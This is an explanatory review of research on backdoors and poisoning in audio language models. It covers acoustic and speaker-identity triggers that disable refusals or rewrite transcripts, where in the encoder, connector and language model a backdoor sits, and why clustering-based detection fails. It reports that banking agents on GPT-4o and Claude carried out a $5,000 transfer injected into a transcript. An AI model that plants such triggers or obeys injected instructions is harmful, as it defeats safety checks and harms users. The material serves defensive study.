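The models tested in *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) refused requests with harmful wording about as often in speech as in text. For such requests, there was little sign that audio models start with less secure refusals, a weakness that might make them easier to poison than text models. The models did much worse when only the voice or the background signalled the danger, for example when a child asked how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The leading models could usually identify the speaker as a child if asked, and responded appropriately when the prompt said so in words, but often ignored the same cue in the sound. Normal training evidently does little to connect how a recording sounds with the decision to refuse, while poisoned training teaches the model to connect them in a way that serves the attacker.

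Vocal delivery can weaken refusals even in a model that nobody has tampered with. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, kept the words of harmful requests fixed and varied the delivery. They used one synthetic voice for most styles and matched the loudness of all recordings. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers several times as often to highly aroused speech as to neutral speech. Emotional wording in a flat voice had a much smaller effect. GPT-4o showed the same tendency to a lesser degree.

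Qian and Li also found that faster speech made harmful answers more common, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that speeding up recordings hardly changed Qwen2-Audio's behaviour. The two studies used different requests and judges. Qian and Li also had the speech software generate fast speech directly, which can change more than the pace. Even their largest effects were far below the 100% that poisoned training achieved with speed and emotion as triggers.

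Qian and Li suggest that safety training may contain too little emotional speech. In the toy model, this would mean w is above zero for aroused speech before any poisoning, so an attacker using emotion as the trigger would need to raise it less. That could help explain why Lin and colleagues' emotion trigger needed so few poisoned recordings. It would not explain the success of background noise, for which there is no comparable evidence.

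Harmless training can also weaken refusals in audio models. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, this happens because the language model learned its refusals from text, and no safety training with audio reinforced them. The study fine-tuned audio models without changing their encoders, so any change in refusals had to come from the rest of the model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 0.19% to as much as 37.69% after training on harmless recordings that the encoder placed close to harmful ones.

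To find out where the refusals weakened, the study calculated a "refusal direction" for each layer of the language model:

r = mean vector for refused requests − mean vector for answered requests

A request's internal vector extends further along r when the model leans more strongly towards refusing. After harmless fine-tuning with audio, this signal collapsed in layers 20 to 26 of 28. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought harmful answers on AdvBench back to almost zero, which suggests the models could still recognise what they should refuse.

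The evidence for the late layers is much stronger for Audio Flamingo 3 than for Qwen2.5-Omni. Before fine-tuning, Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40 of the 520 harmful requests, but Qwen2.5-Omni answered only one, so Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal direction depends on the peculiarities of a single request. The two models also differ in whether audio is the weak point. For Audio Flamingo 3, fine-tuning on one set of harmless recordings raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.69% to 20.19%, while fine-tuning on transcripts of the same recordings lowered it to 2.12%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuning on transcripts usually weakened safety more than fine-tuning on recordings.

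If clean preference training can leave a backdoor in place but inactive, harmless fine-tuning might reactivate it. In the toy model, b was −15 after DPO and the model refused nearly everything. If harmless audio training then raised b to −7, the model would still refuse 99.9% of plain requests but comply with 95% of triggered ones. A developer could test this prediction by fine-tuning a repaired model on ordinary recordings and measuring the attack success rate again.

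### Does the trigger have to survive the middle layers?

A backdoor triggered by an angry voice cannot work if the language model loses information about the speaker's emotion before it chooses an answer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, found signs of this loss in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. They trained simple classifiers to recognise a speaker's age, gender and emotion from the vectors in each layer. Accuracy was high in layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and then declined almost to chance. At layer 7, the models also became much better at representing what the speaker wanted. Yang and colleagues conclude that models trained mainly on the content of speech suppress information about the voice.

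Koduru and colleagues found a much smaller loss in the same Qwen model. Their classifiers for speaking style were about 81% accurate just after the connector and still 74% accurate in the last layer. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy stayed between 78% and 80% throughout. The studies used different recordings and categories, and whispering or laughter may be easier to recognise than a speaker's age. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) is also evidence against general suppression. In Qwen3-Omni, a newer model, words for the speaker's role or mood became readable in the middle layers, before the model produced any output.

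Even strong suppression might not stop a backdoor, because poisoned training only has to preserve whether the trigger is present. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied text models that switch languages in response to a trigger, and found the trigger's representation between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In a 28-layer model, that would be roughly layers 2 to 7, where Yang and colleagues could still recognise vocal cues. A backdoored audio model could detect the trigger there and pass on a simple signal, even if later layers discarded the rest of the emotional detail.

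Such a signal might be hard to recognise. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a Latin phrase made a text model switch from English to French, but language classifiers still identified the model's internal vectors as English well into the later layers. The trigger's signal travelled separately from the model's normal representation of language. By analogy, a classifier for anger could show nothing unusual even after a model's backdoor had detected an angry voice.

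### What nobody has traced yet

These findings suggest that a model with an acoustic backdoor might detect the trigger in its early layers, carry a signal forward and weaken refusal near the final layers. Each step has some support, but the evidence comes from different models. In a backdoored text model, *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) found that the trigger lowered the internal refusal signal even when the user's request stayed the same. Qian and Li saw a similar shift in Qwen2-Audio, which had no backdoor, when the speech was emotional, but they call their internal analysis exploratory. In the study of harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal weakened without any trigger.

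No published study seems to have traced how a refusal backdoor works inside an audio language model. Lin and colleagues measured only the model's answers and left the internal mechanism to future work. Fortier and colleagues traced backdoors through the parts of a speech model, but none of those backdoors affected refusals. In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues still named these two studies as the closest earlier research on audio.

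## Which part of the model carries the backdoor?

In the recognition tasks that Fortier and colleagues studied, the audio encoder carried most of the backdoor. Poisoning the encoder alone worked almost as well as poisoning the whole model. Poisoning only the language model never produced the attacker's transcript, but it did change the reported emotion a little over half the time. A backdoor that switches off refusals probably relies more on the language model, because refusals depend heavily on its middle and late layers.

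### A typewriter click and four tasks

Fortier and colleagues presented the study at Interspeech, a speech research conference, in 2026. A 2025 version, *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, describes some of the experiments in more detail. Both versions use a modified form of SpeechLLM, an open system that transcribes a recording and describes the speaker.

The encoder, WavLM, has 24 layers, and the team trained the last 15. A connector with three convolutional layers combines neighbouring vectors from WavLM and passes the results to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The team left TinyLlama's own parameters unchanged and trained adapters for it, so "poisoning the language model" means training these adapters on poisoned data.

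The trigger was a typewriter click lasting about a fifth of a second, as loud as the speech and placed at a random point in the recording. The researchers planted a separate backdoor for each of four tasks. The table gives the results from the 2025 version.

| Task | Recordings | Attacker's answer | Attack success rate | Performance on clean recordings, unpoisoned and poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
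| Transcription | Audiobooks | A fixed sentence | 99.2% | Word error rate 2.5% and 2.1% |
| Emotion | Actors reading 12 sentences | Angry | 99.3% | Accuracy 61.2% and 64.2% |
| Gender | Celebrities | Female | 94.4% | Accuracy 98.1% and 94.0% |
| Age | Celebrities | 25 | 94.2% | Average error 5.19 and 5.22 years |

The success rate counts only recordings for which the attacker's answer is wrong, so a truly angry voice cannot inflate it. The transcription and emotion attacks also worked with three other encoders, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, with success rates of 91% to 94% for transcription and about 99% for emotion.

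### Poisoning one part at a time

To find out which components matter, Fortier and colleagues ran three sets of experiments on transcription and emotion tasks. In one set, they kept one component from a clean model fixed and trained the other two on poisoned data. In another, they kept two clean components fixed and trained only the third on poisoned data. In the last set, they took one component from a fully poisoned model and trained new versions of the other two on clean data, as a developer might after downloading a tampered encoder.

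| Setup | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model poisoned | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Only the encoder poisoned | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Only the language model poisoned | 0% | 57.1% |
| Poisoned encoder reused, other parts trained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |

The full attack on emotion reached 99.3% in the 2025 version and 93.7% in the later one, so a gap of a few points between two setups means little, but the larger gaps are more informative. Ordinary mistakes cannot explain the 57.1% and 63.5% for emotion. If a model that is right 61% of the time spread its errors evenly over the five wrong emotions, it would call about 8% of the recordings of other emotions angry.

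Fortier and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the "pillar" of backdoor learning, followed by the connector and then the language model. They suggest that the language model could not learn the backdoor on its own because it only turns existing information about the speech into text. This claim is too strong for emotion, where the poisoned adapters alone produced the attacker's answer in 57.1% of cases.

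The comparison also puts the language model at a disadvantage. An encoder in training can learn to represent the click as strongly as the attack requires, but the language model's adapters can use only what the clean encoder and connector pass on. The 0% for transcription may therefore mean that too little of the click reached the adapters, though some must have, because they learned the emotion attack. The experiments that kept one component clean also suggest that a clean encoder passes on some of the click, because a backdoor could form even when the encoder was the clean component.

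The poisoned encoder worked even though the connector and language model behind it were clean. Presumably, it learned to turn a recording with clicks into vectors much like those it would produce for someone speaking the attacker's sentence. The clean components then transcribed that sentence correctly. An encoder can fake an angry voice in the same way.

### Reusing a poisoned part

The encoder was the only reused component that passed on a backdoor, and it did so only for emotion. The poisoned connector and adapters had no effect once the researchers trained the rest of the model on clean data.

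This is compatible with the results of Yun and colleagues, whose tampered encoders ruined transcription even after developers had adapted them, because that attack only had to destroy information. Fortier and colleagues wanted to produce a particular sentence, which requires the later components to interpret the altered vectors as the attacker intended.

A poisoned connector can be much more dangerous if nobody retrains the parts around it. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who downloads a connector and combines it with the original encoder and language model. The researchers poisoned the connectors of two multimodal models, PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, using one example and 49 variants of it. The attack succeeded in up to 99.9% of cases, and clean inputs never produced the attacker's output.

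The triggers were also very different. Fortier and colleagues used an ordinary click, while Wang and colleagues computed small changes to each input that moved its internal representation towards a chosen point. An attacker who can edit the input file this precisely doesn't need a sound that the encoder already represents well. The result still matters for refusals because it shows that altered vectors can make an untouched language model produce text of the attacker's choice.

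### Following the click through the model

Fortier and colleagues next looked for the point at which the reused encoder's backdoor disappeared. They took 100 test recordings for each task, with and without the click, and compared the internal vectors of each pair by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a clean model, the click hardly changed the direction. In the poisoned encoder, average similarity fell to 0.62 for transcription, an angle of about 52 degrees, and to between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks.

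After the same pairs passed through a connector trained on clean data, the vectors with and without the click were almost identical again for transcription, gender and age, and the backdoor no longer worked. For emotion, similarity rose only to 0.93, an angle of about 22 degrees, and the attack still succeeded in 63.5% of cases. The size of the shift in the encoder was therefore a poor predictor of whether the backdoor would survive, since transcription had the largest shift and lost the backdoor completely.

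Transcription probably needs a large shift because the attacker has to replace a whole sentence rather than a single label, which is the same reason it needed clicks throughout the recording.

Fortier and colleagues suggest that a backdoor survives clean training when the attacker's answer is plausible for the recording. A transcript of words that nobody said contradicts the audio, and so does the label "female" for most male voices. Emotion is more ambiguous, as the clean model's 61% accuracy shows, and a frightened voice might pass for an angry one.

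A toy calculation shows why ambiguity could help the attacker. Suppose the trigger's remaining signal adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the attacker's answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. If p starts at 2%, as it might for gender, it rises to about 8%, which is too low to change the model's answer. If p starts at 30%, as it might for emotion, it rises to about 66%, which makes the attacker's answer the most likely one.

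The explanation fits the four tasks, but only the emotion backdoor survived, and emotion differs from the other tasks in more than ambiguity. It was the only task that used the actors' recordings, with their 12 repeated sentences. Age also fits the explanation less well. The clean model's average error was about five years, so 25 is a plausible answer for a speaker of 28, yet the age backdoor did not survive in the reused encoder. If plausibility helps a backdoor survive, this one should have survived best for speakers close to 25. Breaking down the results by true age could test this.

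### Why clustering found gender instead of the poison

If poisoned recordings form their own group inside the model, a developer could find and delete them. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced a method based on this idea. A poisoned classifier gives the same label to real examples of a class and to examples with the trigger, but for different reasons, so the two kinds of example should produce different internal vectors. The method collects the vectors of all training examples with a given label, reduces their dimensions, and splits them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.

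The developer still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), the original method uses cluster size. Clean data tends to split into two clusters of similar size, whereas if 10% of the data is poisoned, one cluster should contain about 10%. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of malware classifiers, reports that the standard software treats any cluster with less than 35% of the examples as poisoned.

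The method depends on latent separability, which *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) defines as the assumption that clean and poisoned examples form separate clusters within the target class, while every other class forms only one. That paper investigates attacks that deliberately suppress the separation. Fortier and colleagues did not try to suppress it, so their data should have been a fairly easy test for the method.

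They reduced the vectors from the poisoned encoder to 20 dimensions, then applied the method to them. Transcription has no classes, so they mixed 500 poisoned recordings with 10,000 clean ones. For the age task, they treated everyone from 18 to 32 as one class.

With two clusters, the method failed on all four tasks. For transcription, emotion and age, it mostly separated men from women. One age cluster was 98% male and 35% poisoned, so deleting it would have removed almost two clean recordings for every poisoned one. The encoder represents many properties of a voice at once, and the speaker's gender affected the vectors more than the click did.

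The gender attack is an exception because its poisoned examples were men labelled as women, so a split by gender among the examples labelled as women would have found the poison. The split did not appear, probably because the backdoor works by making those men's vectors resemble women's, which weakens the difference that would have exposed the poison.

Two clusters were too few to show the separation between poisoned and clean recordings. With four, the poisoned recordings fell into a single cluster for every task. In the emotion data, two of the other clusters reflected gender. In another cluster, 84% of the recordings were of the sentence "It's eleven o'clock", which 72 actors had read.

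Fortier and colleagues settled on four clusters by trial and error, knowing which recordings they had poisoned. A developer without that knowledge could not tell how many clusters to use or which one to delete. The usual size rule, which marks a cluster as poisoned if it holds less than 35% of the data, also fails with four clusters. At most two clusters can hold 35% or more, since three would exceed 100%, so the rule always marks at least two as poisoned, even in clean data.

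Cluster size is unreliable for another reason. The attacker relabelled about 8.3% of all the emotion recordings as angry. If the six emotions were equally common, another 16.7% were truly angry, so a third of the recordings labelled angry were poisoned. Even if clustering had separated the poisoned recordings perfectly, their cluster would have been only just below the 35% limit.

### Would a refusal backdoor sit in the same place?

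Nobody seems to have poisoned the encoder, connector and language model separately to switch off refusals, so the answer has to be inferred. The recognition experiments may not apply to refusals because they used a small language model, an unusual trigger and a different kind of payload.

The most important difference is probably the payload. A recognition backdoor makes the model misdescribe a recording, which an encoder can cause by producing features that resemble those of a different recording, such as an angry voice. A backdoor that bypasses safety alignment has to make the model comply with a harmful request rather than misdescribe a sound, so the encoder would have to preserve the request and add something that weakens the refusal, in effect a built-in jailbreak. The connector attack by Wang and colleagues suggests that this might be possible, but it is harder than imitating another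 recording.

Evidence from unpoisoned models also points to the language model. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) measured how strongly a model leans towards refusing when it chooses the first token of its answer:

G = log Σ e^z (refusal openings) − log Σ e^z (compliant openings)

Here z is the model's score for a token. Refusal openings include "I'm" and "Sorry", and compliant ones include "Sure" and "Here". A higher G means the model leans more towards refusal.

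The researchers calculated the average difference between the internal vectors for harmful and harmless spoken requests, removed that component at one point in the model, and measured the change in G. In Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85 for harmful requests before any removal.

| Where Foo and Lee removed the component | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Connector | −0.013 |
| Language model, layer 8 | −0.10 |
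| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Four other audio models showed the same broad pattern, with the largest effects in the middle and late layers of the language model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction calculated from written requests worked almost as well on speech as one calculated from recordings, which suggests that the model reuses refusals it learned from text. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also places refusals in text models mainly in the middle layers. It transplanted weights between models and found that the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, matter more than the attention parts, which combine information across positions.

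Foo and Lee caution that their tests show what the first token depends on, not where the model computes whether to refuse. Their harmless requests followed templates. With more natural ones, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79 but was still far larger than at layer 8. A lower G did not always produce a harmful answer. Removing the component turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's. Setting the encoder's whole output to zero lowered G by 4.7, so the audio still matters even though the effect at the connector was tiny.

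They also found that harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly distinguishable at layer 8, yet removing the difference there barely changed G. This matters for the embedding shifts, because a difference between two sets of vectors does not prove that the model uses it. Fortier and colleagues measured such differences without intervening on them. Krčo and colleagues did intervene, and triggered a payload in 12 of 16 recordings by copying one late encoder layer between models.

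The click may also have made the encoder look more important than it would be for other triggers. A clean encoder barely responded to the click, so some component had to learn to amplify it. Speaking style needs less amplification, because it was still easy to recognise in the connector's output in the unpoisoned Qwen models that Koduru and colleagues examined. A language model could therefore learn to associate a speaking style with compliance while the encoder stays clean.

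Text models show that a language model can carry a backdoor once the trigger reaches it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the attention heads (small units that move information between positions) involved in detecting a trigger overlapped with those that normally represent the output language. Of all the distinct heads in the two groups, 18% to 43% belonged to both. A refusal backdoor might similarly use parts that already help produce refusals.

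Lin and colleagues may already have planted such a backdoor without changing an encoder, but they do not say in their main text which components they trained. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* notes that developers typically leave the encoder fixed when they fine-tune an audio language model. If Lin and colleagues did the same, their 100% success rates for speed and emotion triggers came entirely from changes to components after the encoder. In that case, the clean encoder most likely passes on information about the trigger, and the language model has learned how to respond to it. A backdoor triggered by an unusual sound, such as a faint click, might also require a poisoned encoder or connector.

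It is less clear whether a refusal backdoor would survive if a developer reused the poisoned part. Under Fortier and colleagues' plausibility argument, training on refusals of harmful requests should help erase the backdoor, because compliance contradicts the correct answer. Training on ordinary conversations would create no such conflict, since a helpful reply is usually correct. The same poisoned part could therefore lose its backdoor in one product and keep it in another, depending on each developer's training data.

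## Can ordinary speech set off a backdoor with no attacker present?

Ordinary speech can set off a backdoor if the trigger is a particular person's voice. Krčo and colleagues described backdoors that activate when the actor Judi Dench speaks, without any added sound or editing of the recording. A naturally fast pace, an upset tone or a noisy room might also set one off. Lin and colleagues used triggers of this kind to switch off refusals, but nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen by accident.

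### A person's voice as the trigger

The attacker in this scenario has access to a model's fine-tuning and to public recordings of the target, such as a politician or chief executive. The attacker does nothing more once the model is in use. Two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with cloned speech, were enough to plant the backdoor.

The training has two stages. A speech recogniser normally learns to produce the same transcript whoever is speaking, so the first stage trains the model to tell many speakers apart, which makes identity more prominent in the encoder. The second stage ties one identity to the payload by training the model on the target's speech paired with the attacker's chosen output, and on other people's speech paired with correct transcripts.

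In the main experiment, the payload replaced the whole transcript with "I am hacked". Krčo and colleagues tested each model on 190 new recordings of Dench, 80 recordings of other people from the same celebrity collection, and several public test sets, including FLEURS, which consists of sentences read aloud. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model | Attack success rate | False activation, other celebrities | False activation, FLEURS |
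|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium (speech recogniser) | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Parakeet (speech recogniser) | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (audio language model) | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B (audio language model) | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

The runs behind these averages differed widely. Whisper-medium's 90.2% success rate has a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points, so one of the three runs succeeded only about 74% of the time. Its false activation rate of 1.7% is consistent with one run having four false activations in 80 recordings and the other two having none.

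Dench was also an unusually easy target. Whisper-medium's average success rates ranged from 49.9% to 67.7% with four other actors (Dev Patel, Michael Sheen, Naomi Watts and Ryan Gosling). Average rates across these four voices were much lower for the audio language models, at 20.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, 32.0% for the 3B version, 18.0% for Qwen3-Omni and 19.0% for Voxtral. The high rates for audio language models therefore depend on a single voice. The larger recogniser Whisper-large still averaged 86.8%, so the method can work well on other people.

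### Who else sets it off?

The two Qwen models produced the payload for a fifth to a quarter of the FLEURS sentences, none of which Dench had read. These false activations account for nearly all of the damage to the models' transcription. If 26.1% of the 3B model's transcripts are entirely wrong and the rest keep the original word error rate of 5.9%, the overall rate should be

0.261 × 100% + 0.739 × 5.9% ≈ 30.5%

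The measured rate was 30.9%. A developer who ran this standard test would find the phrase "I am hacked" all over the results.

Krčo and colleagues suggest that the text prompt in these models dilutes the backdoor and that the second stage overwrites some of their earlier training. The choice of clean examples may matter too. These came from the celebrity collection and LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and false activation was low on both. The models may have learned to treat unfamiliar kinds of recording as the target, although false activation was only 4.3% for the 3B model and 0.2% for the 7B model on VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speeches that was also absent from the training.

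People who sound like the target can also set off the backdoor by accident. For each target, Krčo and colleagues used voice-comparison software to pick the 16 speakers with the most similar voices, and played 20 recordings of each. When the target was Watts, 10.9% of these recordings set off the backdoor in Whisper-medium, and they came from 10 of the 16 speakers. When the target was Sheen, almost none set it off.

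A more reliable backdoor can also be less selective. Whisper-large responded to 99.5% of Dench's recordings, compared with 90.2% for Whisper-medium, but it also had a higher false activation rate for the voices closest to Dench's (7.2% compared with 2.8%). In a separate group of 16 people with Dench's accent, two speakers, with 40 recordings between them, caused all 22 false activations. The similarity score did not reliably predict which speakers would set off the backdoor.

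The backdoor usually survived poor sound. Whisper-medium's success rate was 81.4% with noise added at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and 83.5% with moderate echo. Removing the frequencies that a traditional telephone line does not carry lowered the rate to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49 points across three runs. A spread that large means the backdoor worked nearly every time in one run and almost never in another, so whether a phone call activates it seems to depend largely on chance differences in training.

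### Does the model really use the speaker's identity?

To find the mechanism, Krčo and colleagues compared Whisper-medium after both stages with a version trained for the same number of steps on the second stage alone. A probe (a simple classifier trained on internal vectors) could tell Dench from other speakers with about 98% accuracy in the last encoder layer of both versions, so information about her identity was present even without the first stage.

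The first training stage made Dench's voice far more prominent in the encoder's vectors. Whether Dench was speaking accounted for 72% of the variation along the direction in which the vectors vary most after two-stage training, compared with less than 1% after one-stage training.

To find out whether the backdoor uses this information, they also used activation patching. They took 16 recordings of Dench that produced the payload in the two-stage model but not in the one-stage model. When they replaced the output of one late encoder layer in the one-stage model with that of the same layer in the two-stage model, the one-stage model produced the payload for 12 of the 16 recordings. Patching in the opposite direction, at any layer from the seventh onward, stopped the backdoor in the two-stage model.

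This is good evidence that the late encoder layers carry the signal that activates the payload. But the one-stage model already had a backdoor for the same voice and phrase, which these recordings had failed to trigger, so the experiment does not show that the copied signal would affect a clean model.

The first stage's effect on false activations is less certain. The text comparing the two methods gives a false activation rate of 2.5% with one stage and 0% with two, but the main results table gives 1.7% for two-stage training, which would reduce the advantage to less than one recording in 80. The first stage more clearly helps preserve ordinary transcription. On LibriSpeech, the word error rate was 5.4% after one-stage training and 4.2% after two-stage training, compared with 3.5% for the original model.

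### Changed meanings and bank transfers

A false transcript of three words is easy to notice, so Krčo and colleagues also tried a payload that reverses the meaning of what the target says. The model had to insert or remove a "not" and leave the rest unchanged, turning "I did approve it" into "I did not approve it". This worked for 35.0% of suitable recordings of Dench on Whisper-medium, with 1.6% false activation. Without the first training stage, the success rate was 12.6%. False activation without that stage was 1.6% according to the paper's text but 4.0% according to its table.

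The attack also damaged ordinary transcription, raising the word error rate on FLEURS from 6.7% to 19.7%. A developer might well reject such a model without suspecting a backdoor. The success rate may be low partly because the correct output differs for every sentence, while "I am hacked" is always the same.

The third payload targeted software agents that act on a transcript. The tampered speech model transcribed Dench's words and added an instruction to transfer $5,000. Krčo and colleagues passed the altered transcript to an agent in a simulated bank and checked whether the transfer went through. The agents had no backdoor of their own and were built on either GPT-4o or one of three Claude models from Anthropic.

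| Speech model | Instruction added | GPT-4o made the transfer | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | 57.3% | 82.3% | 70.8% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 94.8% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 48.9% |

The agents' transfer rates are based only on transcripts that contained the added instruction. For Whisper-medium and Claude Opus, the chance that a recording of Dench led to a transfer was therefore about 77% (0.932 × 0.823). The paper's abstract gives different figures, with the instruction added to 96.9% of transcripts and a highest transfer rate of 87.5%. The table is probably more reliable because it matches the detailed description of the experiment.

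The agents had little reason to object, because the experimenters presented the transcript as the user's own request and people often ask banks to transfer money. But the added instruction appears in plain words in the transcript, so an assistant that read the transfer back and waited for confirmation would probably catch most of these attacks.

False activation would cause trouble for the attacker here. Whisper-medium added the instruction to 1.7% of recordings of people other than the target. At that rate, a bank handling 10,000 spoken requests a day would receive about 170 unwanted instructions daily and would soon investigate.

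None of the three payloads removed a refusal. The evidence that an acoustic trigger can remove one still comes from Lin and colleagues, who applied their triggers deliberately.

### Fast, upset and noisy speech

In their main text, Lin and colleagues report no test with people who naturally talk fast, sound upset or speak over traffic.

The risk from fast talkers depends on what the model learned. A natural fast talker may never activate the backdoor if the model responds to slight distortions left by the software that sped up the recordings. If it responds to pace, the threshold could lie well within the normal range of speech. The synthetic requests in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* average 12.1 words, and the neutral versions last 7.4 seconds, which is about 98 words a minute. Speeding them up by a quarter would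 give about 122, still slower than many ordinary conversations, which often run at around 150. If Lin and colleagues' plain recordings were similarly slow, a model that responds to pace could treat even unhurried speech as fast.

Clean training data can strongly affect such a threshold, as an image experiment shows. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face-recognition models with a backdoor triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses. Of 15 other pairs, only one caused any false activation. But three of the ten people in the clean training data wore glasses, and when new models were trained without those three, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. Similarly, training an audio model on clean examples of refusals to harmful requests in naturally fast speech might keep ordinary fast talkers from activating its backdoor.

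Even when a model has learned a trigger's threshold well, inputs close to it can still activate the backdoor by mistake. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in object detectors triggered by the spatial relationship between two objects, which varies continuously, as speaking pace does. Between 0.47% and 3.92% of video frames outside the chosen range activated it. In the video the researchers examined more closely, the errors came from frames very near the limit.

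*EmoBack* provides direct evidence that emotion in unedited human speech can trigger a backdoor, though only in speaker identification. The attack success rate reached up to 98.9%, and sad and neutral voices were among the most effective triggers. A backdoor triggered by a neutral voice would activate constantly in everyday use. But the classifiers had a fixed set of speakers, so the test recordings came from the same people as the training data, who were acting out emotions on request.

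Emotion recognisers trained on acted speech often do badly on natural recordings, according to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026). A backdoor trained on acted anger might likewise miss a customer who is really angry, or respond to one who is just speaking loudly. *AffectDF* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake speech, compares one of the collections used in *EmoBack* with podcast recordings. In the English part of that collection, ten people read the same 350 sentences in five emotional styles under studio-like conditions, while the podcasts contain many speakers, topics and microphones.

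In text models, inputs that only resemble the trigger can activate a backdoor. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, trained four models to give a fixed reply to emotionally written requests. Neutral requests never activated the backdoor, but when the researchers added emoji, capital letters and repeated punctuation, 45.3% of them did. Emoji alone were enough in 31.0% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that surface features alone cannot trigger the backdoor, but 45.3% is a high rate of false activation, and tests using only plain requests would have missed it.

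The closest evidence on background noise is an experiment by Xin and colleagues in which live cicadas activated a backdoor in a keyword classifier. In their tests with recorded rain, a tenth of a second of sound gave an attack success rate above 90%, so a brief everyday sound might be enough. They did not count how often other background sounds activated the backdoor by mistake.

### What would a proper test sample?

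Ordinary recordings contain few harmful requests, so they would rarely reveal a backdoor that disables refusals. A tester could ask volunteers to make such requests in their own words, some of them in a hurry or in a noisy room. The tester could also train a second model with the same trigger but a harmless, conspicuous payload, such as saying a fixed phrase. Any recording could then reveal a false activation, although the two models might not learn exactly the same rule.

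Research on smart speakers offers a model for the second approach. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) played television programmes, news and speech collections to 11 devices to find sounds that activated them without the wake word. They played each 24-hour sample twice and repeated every suspicious passage ten times, because the same sound did not always activate a device. Over 13 days of English audio, Microsoft's Cortana speaker activated by mistake almost 200 times and Apple's fewer than ten. Six hours of noise without speech activated none of the devices, so testing with noise alone would have missed the problem.

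In a test for false activations, the number of speakers matters more than the number of recordings, because the activations can cluster in a few people. If 16 randomly chosen speakers never activate a backdoor, up to 17% of the population could still do so, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 speakers without a single activation. One suitable collection is MSP-Podcast 2.0, which *NaturalVoices* (2025) lists as having 409 hours of spontaneous speech from 3,641 people, with emotion labels. For comparison, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports false activation rates of 0.1% to 1.2% for word-based triggers in text agents, tested on 5,000 ordinary requests per configuration.

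The sample should also cover the full range of pace. *Prosody-controllable spontaneous TTS with neural HMMs* (2022) found that speaking rate varies much more in spontaneous speech than in scripted conversation, so recordings of people reading aloud would contain too few very fast passages. A tester can divide recordings into groups by pace and calculate

overall false activation = Σₖ pₖ · fₖ

where pₖ is the share of real requests in group k and fₖ the false activation rate in that group. Suppose that 80% of requests have an ordinary pace and activate the backdoor 1% of the time, 15% are brisk and do so 10% of the time, and 5% are very fast and do so 90% of the time. The overall rate is 6.8%, and two thirds of it comes from the very fast group. A test with only ordinary speakers would report 1%.

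*Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) cites evidence that estimates of speaking rate stabilize only after about 12 seconds on average. A seven-second request is too short to measure pace reliably, so the tester would need other speech by the same person from the same conversation.

Finally, the tester has to compare the results with those of the original model. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* reports that an untampered MiniCPM-o failed to refuse 23.7% of harmful requests in an angry synthetic voice, compared with 5.2% in a neutral one. The effect of pace differs between models, so the tester cannot apply a correction measured on one model to another. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests, faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more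 of them and MiMo-V2-Omni fewer.

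## Can such backdoors be detected or removed?

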